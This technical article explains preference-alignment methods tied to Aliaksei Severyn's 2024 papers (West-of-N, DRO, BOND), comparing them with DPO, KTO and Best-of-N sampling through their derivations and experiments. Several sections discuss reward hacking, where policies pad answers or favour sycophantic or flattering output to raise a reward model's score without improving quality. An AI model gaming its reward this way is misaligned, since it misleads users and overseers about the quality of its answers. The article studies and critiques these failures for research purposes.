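# Aliaksei Severyn's alignment papers and their relation to DPO, KTO and Best-of-N sampling

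## Background: Severyn's three papers and the methods they answered

Aliaksei Severyn is a natural language processing researcher at Google who co-authored three 2024 papers on preference alignment, the stage of training in which a language model learns to give the kind of answers people prefer. The papers introduced West-of-N, DRO and BOND, methods meant to reduce the human effort or computing that alignment requires. Developers have to collect human judgments, usually as comparisons between two answers. If they use a popular shortcut called Best-of-N, they also need extra computing every time a user asks something.

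dblp's *Aliaksei Severyn*, his entry in a computer science bibliography, starts in 2010 with support vector machines for tree-structured data and includes a 2015 doctoral thesis from the University of Trento. Until about 2017 he published mostly on ranking answers to questions and on classifying sentiment in tweets and YouTube comments. Text editing came next: models that correct or shorten a sentence by tagging words to keep or delete, which saves writing the whole sentence out again. Cost was already a theme there. One of the abstracts on Google Research's *Aliaksei Severyn* page reports that such a model can run more than a hundred times faster than a comparable model that writes from scratch. The contributor list in *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, has him as a co-lead of core modeling for the Gemini app, with conversationality as his area. The same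 list names Slav Petrov as overall lead of post-training, the work that includes alignment.

The earliest of the alignment papers is *West-of-N*, by Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, released in January 2024 and revised that October. Severyn is the last of its five authors, all of whom except Alizée Pace had already written together on text editing. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, by Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), introduced DRO, or direct reward optimisation, in May. Severyn is eleventh of its eighteen authors and not among the four marked as equal contributors. The sixth author, Rafael Rafailov of Stanford, was also first author of the paper that introduced DPO, so DRO is hardly a rival group's attack on DPO. *BOND*, by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), followed in July, with Severyn seventeenth of twenty authors, and the machine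 learning conference ICLR published it in 2025. None of the papers lists individual contributions, so their ideas should be credited to the groups rather than to Severyn in particular.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF in three stages, then replaces two of them.

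Developers first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a pre-trained model further on good example answers. The result is the reference policy, written π₀. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the outputs, which here is the language model. The notation π(y|x) means the probability that policy π gives response y to prompt x.

Next, the model writes two responses to each prompt and a person marks the better one. That makes a preference pair, with y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other. To turn such choices into scores, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response depends on how far its reward is ahead:

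P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the formula's predictions. DPO depends on this property.

Developers then fit a reward model to the pairs. The reward model is often the SFT model with an added layer that outputs a single number as the response's score. Training minimizes −log σ(gap) over all the pairs, where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's, and this pushes the preferred response's score above the other's.

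In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximize

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over those same responses, which grows as the policy drifts away from the reference policy. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Without this penalty, the policy would move toward responses unlike any that the reward model learned from, where its scores are unreliable, or would collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Sessa and colleagues add that a policy that moves too far forgets things it learned in pre-training.

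All this takes a lot of compute, because the policy has to generate new responses throughout training, the reward model has to score them, and several large models are in use at once.

### How DPO follows from the same objective

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which researchers knew well before DPO. Define a new policy that takes the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward:

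π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the partition function, the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) over every possible response to the prompt. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For any one prompt, a little algebra turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆)

The policy being trained appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π⋆.

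Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The reference policy gives each half the time, and β is 0.5. The factor exp(r/β) is then 7.39 for the good response and 1 for the bad one. Z is the average of the two factors, 4.19, and the optimal policy gives the good response 88% of the time. If β were 0.1, it would give the good response almost always.

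Z sums over every possible response to a prompt, and a real prompt has far too many to list. Estimating Z by averaging over sampled responses can fail badly. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated that when rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable estimate needs about 10⁴⁰ samples, because very rare responses with very high rewards make up most of the sum. This figure depends on the distribution's long tail. Their method replaces each reward with its rank among the reference policy's responses, and for ranks Z has a known value.

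DPO, direct preference optimization, gets around Z in another way. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π⋆(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the toy case the good response's reward splits into 0.28 + 0.72 and the bad response's into −0.72 + 0.72. The second number, β log Z, is the same in both, since it belongs to the prompt and not to the response. Subtract one reward from the other and it disappears: 0.28 − (−0.72) = 1, the correct gap. And the gap is all that the Bradley-Terry model uses. Put the log-ratios into the reward model's loss in place of the rewards, and the result is a loss for the policy itself:

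loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. Each step makes the preferred response y⁺ more likely and the rejected response y⁻ less likely, and the step is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Without this weighting, training could make the model degenerate.

When a prompt has only one rated response, the term β log Z stays in the equation because there is no second response to subtract. This term measures how good the reference policy's usual answers to that prompt are, which determines how training should use the rating. If a user rates a response 3 out of 5, the response should become more likely if the usual answers are worse than a 3, and less likely if they are better. A second response to some other prompt would not help, because each prompt has its own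 Z. DPO therefore needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, and so do its close relatives IPO and SLiC. Richemond and colleagues write all three as a single loss in which only the function applied to the difference changes. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), the main earlier method for single ratings, does not need pairs, but as they read it, it treats Z as constant across a batch of prompts.

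Preference pairs cost money because paid raters generally supply them, whereas users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to single responses in ordinary use. Richemond and colleagues also expect comparisons to get harder as models improve, since raters then have to choose between two strong answers. Pairs also lose information. When both responses in a pair are better than what the model now writes, DPO still treats one as the loser and lowers its probability relative to the other, a problem that Matrenok and colleagues stress.

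DPO was popular, but how well it compared with full RLHF was not fully settled. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on controlling sentiment, summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it as good as or better than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO in this form is an offline method, meaning that it learns from a fixed dataset. Sessa and colleagues argue that online algorithms, which train on fresh samples from the policy, do better than offline ones, so they made BOND an online algorithm. Richemond and colleagues chose offline training for DRO because it is simpler and needs less computing. Severyn co-wrote both papers, which came out two months apart.

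### Best-of-N and reward hacking

Best-of-N does not train the policy. For each prompt, the reference policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Sessa and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which this simple method reached high rewards while staying close to the reference policy. It requires no reinforcement learning, but it still needs a reward model and therefore preference data.

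Best-of-N sampling uses extra compute at inference, for every answer. Generating sixteen candidates takes about sixteen times as much compute as generating one, for as long as the model is in use, and the returns diminish. Seven samples give a better-than-even chance that at least one is in the top tenth of what the reference policy can write, but a better-than-even chance of reaching the top hundredth takes 69.

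A larger N also increases the risk of reward hacking, a problem Best-of-N shares with RLHF. Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without raising quality, which is possible because the reward model only approximates human judgment. For example, if the raters whose judgments trained the reward model tended to prefer longer answers, it will reward length itself, and a policy trained on it will learn to pad. A correct two-line answer then becomes five paragraphs of restatement that score higher but are worse for the reader.

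Matrenok and colleagues found a strong length bias in models they had trained with DPO and with SimPO, a variant with a built-in correction for length. Methods that used the reward values directly, without first converting them to preferences, showed less of it. So DPO can still lead to reward hacking, even though it leaves out the separate reward model. With Best-of-N, the risk grows with the number of candidates, since a bigger pool is more likely to contain a response that scores well for a bad reason. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N leads to overoptimization, another name for reward hacking. A KL penalty or a modest N limits the damage but doesn't fix the reward model.

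West-of-N reduces the need for human labels by making extra preference pairs out of a model's own responses and adding them to the reward model's training data. DRO removes the need for paired data. It learns from one response and one rating, and trains a second network to estimate the per-prompt constant that DPO cancels. BOND reduces sampling at inference by training the policy so that a single response is about as good as the best of N. These savings are partly offset because West-of-N needs a reward model before it can label anything, DRO has a second network to train, and BOND samples repeatedly during training. West-of-N and BOND can also pass on the reward model's errors. If it scores padded responses too highly, West-of-N will add that error to new training data, and BOND will train it into the policy.

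## West-of-N: using Best-of-N to make preference data

For each prompt, West-of-N keeps the best and worst of the N candidates, hence the name. The two responses become a preference pair for training the reward model, and no person has to judge them. Improving the language model itself still requires reinforcement learning afterward.

### How the method works

Pace and colleagues start with some labeled preference pairs and a set of prompts that have no labels. They train a base preference model on the pairs. This model reads a prompt with two responses and outputs P_θ(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), its estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the first response. The language model then writes N responses to each unlabeled prompt, and the synthetic pair is the one on which the base model's estimate is highest:

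(y⁺, y⁻) = argmax of P_θ(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ | x) over all yᵢ, yⱼ in the pool

Comparing every pair in a pool of 64 responses would take 2,016 comparisons, so West-of-N uses a knockout tournament instead. It first compares the responses in 32 random pairs, then pairs winners with winners and losers with losers, keeping the better of each pair of winners and the worse of each pair of losers until one of each is left. This takes 94 comparisons and approximately identifies the best and worst responses.

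An optional step discards pairs on which the base model was less confident, or pairs whose responses the language model was unlikely to write. The last step trains a new reward model on equal numbers of original and synthetic pairs. This model scores one response at a time because reinforcement learning requires a score for every response. The base model doesn't have to, so it can compare two responses directly, which tends to be more accurate.

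Self-training, in which one model labels data for the next, is much older than West-of-N. Its known weakness is that the second model learns the first one's mistakes, many of which happen when two responses are about equally good. West-of-N avoids most such pairs by taking the best and worst responses from a large pool. If scores follow a normal distribution, two random responses are on average about 1.1 standard deviations apart, while the best and worst of 64 are about 4.7 apart.

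### What the experiments found

Pace and colleagues used three datasets: Reddit TL;DR, where people compared summaries of forum posts; Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues; and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated the responses. The language model and the reward model were both T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) on the first two datasets and Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback. The researchers trained the base model on half of the preference pairs. They generated synthetic pairs from only the prompts in the other half, with N set to 64, and could then compare these with the original labeled pairs.

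They also tried two simpler ways of making pairs on TL;DR. In the table, accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with held-out human comparisons. For the win rate, each reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, and a separately trained judge compared it with a single summary from the SFT model.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
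| The same, plus naive self-training (two samples, ordered by the base model) | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best-of-N against a random response | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus West-of-N | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Naive self-training did slightly worse than no synthetic data, so the gain comes from choosing extreme pairs rather than from having more pairs. The improvement carried over to reinforcement learning. On TL;DR, GPT-4 favored the policy trained with the West-of-N reward model over one trained with all the human labels and over one trained with RLAIF, in which a large language model labels the pairs.

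Across the datasets, West-of-N improved accuracy by up to about 2.3 points, compared with about 1 point from doubling the human data. The two sets of pairs differ in where their responses came from as well as in who labeled them, so this result doesn't show that synthetic labels are better than human ones. The human pairs compare responses that mostly came from other models, while the synthetic pairs are on-policy, and the SFT model was orders of magnitude more likely to produce them. Human labels on the policy's own responses might have helped more than either, but the experiments didn't test this.

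Pace and colleagues think on-policy data is a large part of the explanation, and repeating the procedure partly supported this. After reinforcement learning, they sampled new pairs from the updated policy and trained another reward model. Its accuracy gains on the old human comparisons were smaller, but it was better at choosing among the policy's own responses, as a reward model must during RLHF.

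West-of-N helped less when the base model was weak. It added less on the Anthropic Helpful data than on TL;DR. The Helpful labels are noisy, and the base model reached only 66.9% accuracy on them. This is a problem for a method meant to save labels, since a developer with very few labels will usually have a weak base model. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, found that self-labeling helped little in that situation. They started with only 1,000 human pairs and let the reward model label more, up to eight times the original amount. On TL;DR, its Best-of-16 choices then scored 0.75 under a stronger reward model, up from 0.69. When a well-trained reward model supplied the labels instead, the score reached 1.23. They did not use best-worst selection, so West-of-N might have done better with the same 1,000 pairs.

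With more labels, self-training looks much better. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama3-8B on about 44,000 pairs, one-sixteenth of a large preference dataset. The model then labeled the rest, and they kept only labels with at least 80% confidence. Over three rounds, its score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 68.8 to 84.2, compared with 86.2 when trained on all the human labels. They sampled no new responses, so this result supports West-of-N's filtering step more than the method as a whole.

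### The accuracy theorem and its assumptions

The base model estimates the chance that people prefer one response to another. Pace and colleagues also prove that if this estimate is never off by more than ε, then as N grows without limit, the synthetic pair is in the right order with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

The proof is short. With an unlimited pool, the selected pair has the highest P_θ of all possible pairs. Its true probability can be at most ε below that estimate. The estimate, in turn, is at least as high as the one for the pair on which people agree most, and that one can be at most ε too low. Adding the two errors gives

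P*(selected pair) ≥ max P* − 2ε

The last line of the proof replaces max P* with 1. This assumes that every prompt has some pair of responses whose order is certain, a condition missing from the theorem. The assumption is close to true for most open-ended prompts, because a language model will occasionally write something that nearly everyone would reject. It's less safe for questions on which people disagree. If people prefer even the clearest winner only 90% of the time, an ε of 0.1 guarantees 70% correct labels rather than 80%.

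The bound on the error is the bigger problem. Accuracy on held-out data measures how often the base model is right on typical responses, but ε has to cover its worst mistake on any response. Reward hacking depends on these rare, large mistakes. Suppose one response in a thousand has a quirk, such as repeating the key phrase of the question, that earns it the top score although people dislike it. The chance that a pool contains such a response is 0.2% for a pool of two, 6% for a pool of 64, and 63% for a pool of 1,000. Any such response in the pool wins the tournament and goes into the training data as the preferred response. The quirk would barely lower held-out accuracy, but ε would be close to 1, and the guarantee is no better than a coin toss once ε reaches 0.25. The theorem needs N to grow, but a larger N also makes the search more likely to find the base model's worst error.

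Pace and colleagues raised this danger and expected performance to decline beyond some N. They saw no decline up to N = 64, and GPT-4's agreement with the synthetic labels rose with N. This is good evidence for their models at that pool size, but it may not carry over to weaker base models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found more pronounced hacking when the reward model was trained on noisy labels or less data.

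### Best-worst pairs as training data for DPO

At about the same time, other groups used best-worst pairs to train the language model itself with DPO, usually with about five samples per prompt. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested pools of 5 to 200 responses per prompt from four Llama and Mistral models. They scored the responses with an existing reward model and ran DPO on the best and worst. On AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark with an automatic judge, performance fluctuated or fell as the pool grew, though one Mistral model improved slightly before it declined.

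To find out why, they sorted each prompt's 200 responses by reward and marked seven positions: the minimum, the maximum, the mean μ, and the points one and two standard deviations σ on either side of it. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best pair was usually a preferred response near μ + 2σ and a rejected one near μ − 2σ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pair gave a win rate of 48.18% after correction for answer length, about 3 points above the usual best-worst pair. Pairs that were too close together did badly, with μ + 2σ against μ + σ giving only 34.63%. Best-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss of the six pairings they tracked but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may be so obviously bad that the model learns little from telling it apart.

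Their practical fix is to use the best response in the whole pool as the preferred one and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although under a normal distribution it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. With this rule, performance generally rose as the number of samples increased to 200. At 400 samples, the rule gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-corrected win rate of 49.1%, against 42.0% for best-worst pairs from the same number of samples. But the SimPO paper had already reported 48.2%, only 0.9 points lower, for DPO with best-worst pairs from five samples rather than 400.

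These experiments test DPO training, not reward models, so they don't contradict the West-of-N results. DPO directly lowers the probability of the rejected text relative to the preferred text, while a West-of-N reward model only has to learn which text to score higher. A terrible response could therefore be a poor example for DPO but still be useful for training a reward model.

### How large the pool should be

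The best pool size for reward models also depends on the number of pairs. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyze the case in which labels always follow the true reward and find that N has two opposite effects.

A larger N widens the margin, meaning the gap in score that the reward model should learn between two given responses. A wide margin is easier to learn from few examples. They derive it exactly for a simplified version in which the best and the worst response come from separate pools. Let F(y) be the share of the language model's responses that are no better than y. For two responses y and y′, with y the better one, and leaving out a small correction, the margin is then about

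N · [ log( F(y) / F(y′) ) + log( (1 − F(y′)) / (1 − F(y)) ) ]

For responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles, the bracketed term is about 2.2, so each additional candidate widens the gap by that amount.

A larger N also makes the comparisons more alike. With N = 2, the pairs come from across the quality range, but with a very large N, nearly every pair sets an excellent response against a terrible one. The reward model is then trained on few comparisons between a good response and a fairly good one. Pukdee and colleagues call this a loss of connectivity, and in their analysis the loss can be exponential in N.

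A large pool should therefore help most when pairs are scarce. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs made with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs made with N = 2. The second option needed four times as many labels but half as many responses (16,384 rather than 32,768). With artificial data, though not on UltraFeedback, small pools eventually overtook large ones, by up to 10 points at the largest sample size.

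Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a small N when labels are easy to obtain, and West-of-N labels require no human effort. But Pace and colleagues found that N = 2 did harm and that larger pools helped. The likely reason is that Pukdee and colleagues' analysis assumes correct labels, while West-of-N labels come from an imperfect base model and are made reliable by choosing the best and worst responses. Together, the two results suggest using a pool just large enough to rank the pair correctly, then using the remaining compute on more prompts. Nobody has yet measured that pool size for self-labeled data.

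### Errors that a reward model passes on to its own labels

Choosing extremes and filtering by confidence both remove labels that are wrong by chance, but neither removes a consistent bias. If the base model favors length, the winners of a 64-way tournament will tend to be long and the losers short, and the base model will rank them with high confidence. The human-labeled half of the new reward model's training mix can only partly correct this, because the base model learned its bias from those same pairs. *DeDPO* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes a similar "double-dipping" problem, in which human labels already used to train the labeling model can do little to correct its errors.

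Biases of this kind are common even in good reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The models it tested chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with people more than half the time on vague answers and on jargon.

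Some evidence suggests that self-training can make a reward model worse in one area while its average improves. He and colleagues also trained PairRM, a small ready-made reward model, on its own labels without any new human data. Its average on RewardBench rose from 58.0 to 70.1, mostly because of a large gain on safety questions, but its score on the Chat Hard section fell from 53.3 to 43.0. Gemma-2B's score on Chat Hard also fell, which they attributed to length, since the Chat section favors longer answers, Chat Hard favors simpler ones, and a small model struggles to satisfy both. Pace and colleagues did not report whether West-of-N changed their reward models' preference for length.

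Random labeling errors can strengthen the same bias. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the labels in a share of human preference pairs before training. With half of them swapped, the labels carried no information, but the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.39 with length, up from 0.16 with clean labels.

Repeated rounds give errors more chances to build up. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, studied self-rewarding models, in which one language model both writes the responses and ranks them for DPO. In models of around 7 billion parameters, the gains sometimes faded after several rounds. They suspect this was due to accumulated bias and forced choices between responses of similar quality. To address this, they compare the current model's rankings with those of its previous version and give less weight to labels on which the two disagree. *ConsistRM* (2026) similarly combines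 current labels with those from earlier rounds. These checks should catch unstable labels, but they would miss a preference for length shared by every version of the model.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), however, reports no consistent sign of reward hacking after training a policy over several rounds with one reward model. Its evidence is that scores on mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness stayed roughly stable. Those benchmarks would reveal a loss of ability but might miss a drift toward padded or flattering answers.

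New human judgments are the more direct remedy. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that adding 12 million preference pairs from public datasets, many labeled by language models, did not improve their starting reward model. In a smaller test, filtering new pairs with language models alone added 0.1 points, while having people check them added 2.3. They then used reward models trained on the human-checked data to sort millions more pairs automatically, and performance kept rising. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) likewise found, on a simulated benchmark, that overoptimization tended to decrease over successive rounds with updated feedback. Repeating West-of-N adds new responses in each round but no new human judgments.

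## DRO and KTO: learning from single ratings instead of pairs

KTO and DRO both train on single ratings, such as a user's thumbs-down, so they have no second answer to compare with the rated one. They differ in how they judge whether the rated answer is better or worse than what the model usually writes for that prompt.

### How KTO works

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions. According to this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each further gain or loss matters less to them, and losses matter more than gains of the same size.

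KTO applies this idea to text. Each training example is a prompt and one response, labeled desirable or undesirable. The outcome is the log-ratio, log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), which measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. The loss for one example is

desirable: λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β · (log-ratio − z₀) ) ]

undesirable: λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β · (z₀ − log-ratio) ) ]

Here z₀ is the reference point, σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable examples. Training makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The weights can correct for unbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable examples 10 to 15 times the weight when undesirable ones outnumber them ten to one. Both weights are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion, despite its origins in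 prospect theory.

In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Measuring it would mean sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, KTO uses zero. All the examples in the batch share this value.

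The function σ flattens at both ends, so KTO mostly ignores responses whose log-ratio is far from z₀. With β = 0.1, a response 40 units away gets about 7% of the gradient weight it would get at z₀. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. Downweighting distant responses helps when they are mislabeled, but it can also keep the model from learning from difficult examples that are labeled correctly.

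### KTO's results against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly trained KTO on preference pairs they had split up, labeling the preferred response desirable and the other undesirable. With models of about 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO after SFT was about as good as DPO after SFT. Without SFT, DPO's responses became much longer and tended to ramble, and KTO was significantly better on the 7B and 30B Llama models.

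KTO's largest gain over DPO was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A 7B model scored 39.0% before training on UltraFeedback, 40.0% after training with DPO and 53.5% after training with KTO. On tests of general knowledge and coding, the two methods were within a point of each other. Most of the GSM8K gain seems to come from the flattening of KTO's curve. When the researchers replaced that curve with one shaped like DPO's, the score fell to 42.5%. Removing the reference point instead lowered it only to 49.5%.

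The KTO paper also tests whether KTO benefits from seeing both responses in each pair. Trained on only one response per prompt, KTO still scored 50.0% on GSM8K. On another dataset, keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the training data. KTO's win rate against the SFT target answers was then 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for DPO. That difference is within the margin of error, so KTO about matched DPO with much less data.

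But these labels were easier to learn from than real thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would be. A response counted as desirable because someone had preferred it to another response to the same prompt, so the label already accounted for the prompt's difficulty. A user's thumbs-up may only mean that the question was easy.

### How DRO derives its loss

DRO handles the prompt's difficulty explicitly. Richemond and colleagues start from the same formula for the reward as DPO, but write τ for β and V(x) for the term that cancels in DPO, τ log Z(x):

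r(x,y) − V(x) = τ · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

They call V(x) the value of the prompt. DRO trains one network for the policy and another for V, and penalizes the squared difference between the two sides:

loss = ½ · E[ ( r(x,y) − V(x) − τ · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) )² ]

Suppose τ = 1 and half the reference policy's answers to a prompt earn reward 1 and the other half earn 0. The correct value is log((e + 1)/2), or 0.62. A good answer should then become e^0.38 = 1.46 times as likely, and a bad one 0.54 times.

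For an easy prompt, where every answer earns 1, the correct value is 1, so r − V is zero and the policy should not change. If both prompts shared the baseline of 0.62, training would also push the logged answer to the easy prompt toward being 1.46 times as likely, at the expense of other answers that are just as good. For an impossible prompt, where every answer earns 0, training under the same baseline would push the logged answer down even though the alternatives are no better.

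In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy samples its own answers, so subtracting the wrong baseline makes training noisier but leaves the average update unchanged. DRO learns from answers the policy did not sample, so an error in its baseline, V, changes what the policy learns. Richemond and colleagues prove a bound on this change that grows with the error in V and shrinks as τ increases.

They also prove that the optimal policy and the correct V together minimize the loss, and that no other solution does if the data cover every response the reference policy could give. A log with one rated answer per prompt falls far short of this condition. For the easy prompt above, V = 1 with an unchanged policy fits the single rating perfectly, but so does V = 0.62 with a 1.46-fold increase in the answer's probability. The value network can learn which is right only from ratings of similar prompts.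 DRO therefore depends on how well that network generalizes, which the theorem does not guarantee.

### The experiment comparing DRO with KTO

Richemond and colleagues compared the methods on UltraFeedback, using T5 models and Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons against KTO with the 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% with the 3-billion-parameter model. Its lead shrank more sharply when each method was compared with the SFT model. DRO's win rate rose from 78.9% on the smaller model to 81.5% on the larger one, while KTO's rose from 67.5% to 78.2%. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give little reason to expect DRO to have a large advantage on much bigger models.

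KTO was at a disadvantage in this test. DRO trained on the full scores, while KTO used only whether a score was above or below its batch average, so the same answer could be desirable in one batch and undesirable in another. Richemond and colleagues tried three regularization strengths for KTO. The highest, 5.0, worked best, so an even higher one might have done better. They don't describe a search over KTO's learning rate, the setting that Ethayarajh and colleagues found affects performance most.

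The data were also easier for DRO than real user logs. The ratings did not come from users, and the same prompt could appear with several rated answers, which helps the value network estimate V accurately. Richemond and colleagues say the study was limited in scale and number of tasks.

They also tested how much the second network mattered, in shorter runs with the smaller model:

| Version of DRO | Win rate against SFT |
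|---|---|
| Two networks, separate values | 76.6% |
| Two networks, one value per batch | 72.1% |
| One network, separate values | 55.5% |
| One network, one value per batch | 57.6% |

Sharing one network between the policy and V removed most of the benefit, so DRO's extra memory and compute are hard to avoid. Using separate values instead of one per batch added 4.5 points, which supports the argument against a shared baseline. But even with one value per batch, DRO beat KTO's best result of 67.5%, so much of its lead probably came from something else, such as the full scores or the squared loss.

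### An outside test on mathematics

In *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, KTO and DRO with their own method, DQO. They sampled 20 answers to each training problem and marked each one right or wrong. DRO therefore had no finer scores to learn from than KTO did, which removes one of KTO's disadvantages. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the model always picks the most likely next token. MATH is a set of competition problems.

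| Model | Test | DPO | KTO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | GSM8K | 63.5 | 50.5 | 62.9 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | MATH | 23.2 | 18.6 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned | GSM8K | 82.0 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 68.2 | 61.3 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | 85.4 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | MATH | 58.7 | 58.8 | 58.5 |

DRO performed about as well as DPO without needing pairs, which is the best independent evidence in its favor. It beat KTO by a large margin on Gemma, but that lead disappeared on Qwen2-7B. There, KTO did better on four of five measures when sampled answers and a harder competition test are included.

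The Gemma result may reflect differences in tuning more than differences between the methods. Ji and colleagues tuned DRO separately but ran KTO with the settings they had chosen for DPO, including a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ on Gemma. The revised KTO paper recommends starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher, and says that KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's rate.

DRO also took longer to train, about 6 hours on eight GPUs compared with 4 for DPO or KTO. On the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model, a simpler method, rejection sampling, beat all three on MATH with 71.4%. It trains only on the correct answers.

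DQO extends DRO from whole answers to individual tokens. DRO estimates one value per prompt, while DQO estimates a new value after each token, so the estimate can change at the point where a solution goes wrong. In one example, it fell from 0.67 to 0.10 after the model wrote an incorrect equation. With the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model, DQO solved 74.2% of MATH problems, 7.3 points more than DRO, but with Gemma its lead over DRO was only 0.3 points.

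Other comparisons also suggest that KTO and DPO perform similarly. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), both averaged 4.70 on SmolLM-3B, while on Llama-3.2-3B, KTO averaged 6.31 and DPO 6.45. The models had scored 4.84 and 6.33 before alignment, so neither method changed the scores much, and the results are weak evidence about how the two differ. KTO remains a common baseline for new single-rating methods, as in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026). *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to diffusion language models, which don't write text strictly from left to right.

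### Replacing the learned value with an exact one

QRPO, the method of Matrenok and colleagues, uses the same squared loss as DRO but has no value network. Its rewards are quantiles, meaning a response's rank among the reference policy's responses on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the partition function the same for every prompt:

Z = β · ( exp(1/β) − 1 )

With β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so training makes a response more likely only if it beats about 77% of the reference policy's responses. The target probability is about ten times the original for the best response and about one-fifteenth of the original for a median response.

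On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of test cases passed, QRPO scored 32.7% and DPO 30.2%, both up from 20.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, QRPO's length-corrected score was 10.4 points higher than DPO's with a Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, but the two methods tied with a Mistral model trained on the same data.

Matrenok and colleagues did not test DRO because it had no open implementation and they wanted to compare simple methods. They say that training a policy and a value function together, as DRO does, gives up that simplicity. They also left out KTO, citing earlier results in which it did worse than DPO. Their experiments therefore support the squared loss but don't show whether an exact constant works better than DRO's learned one.

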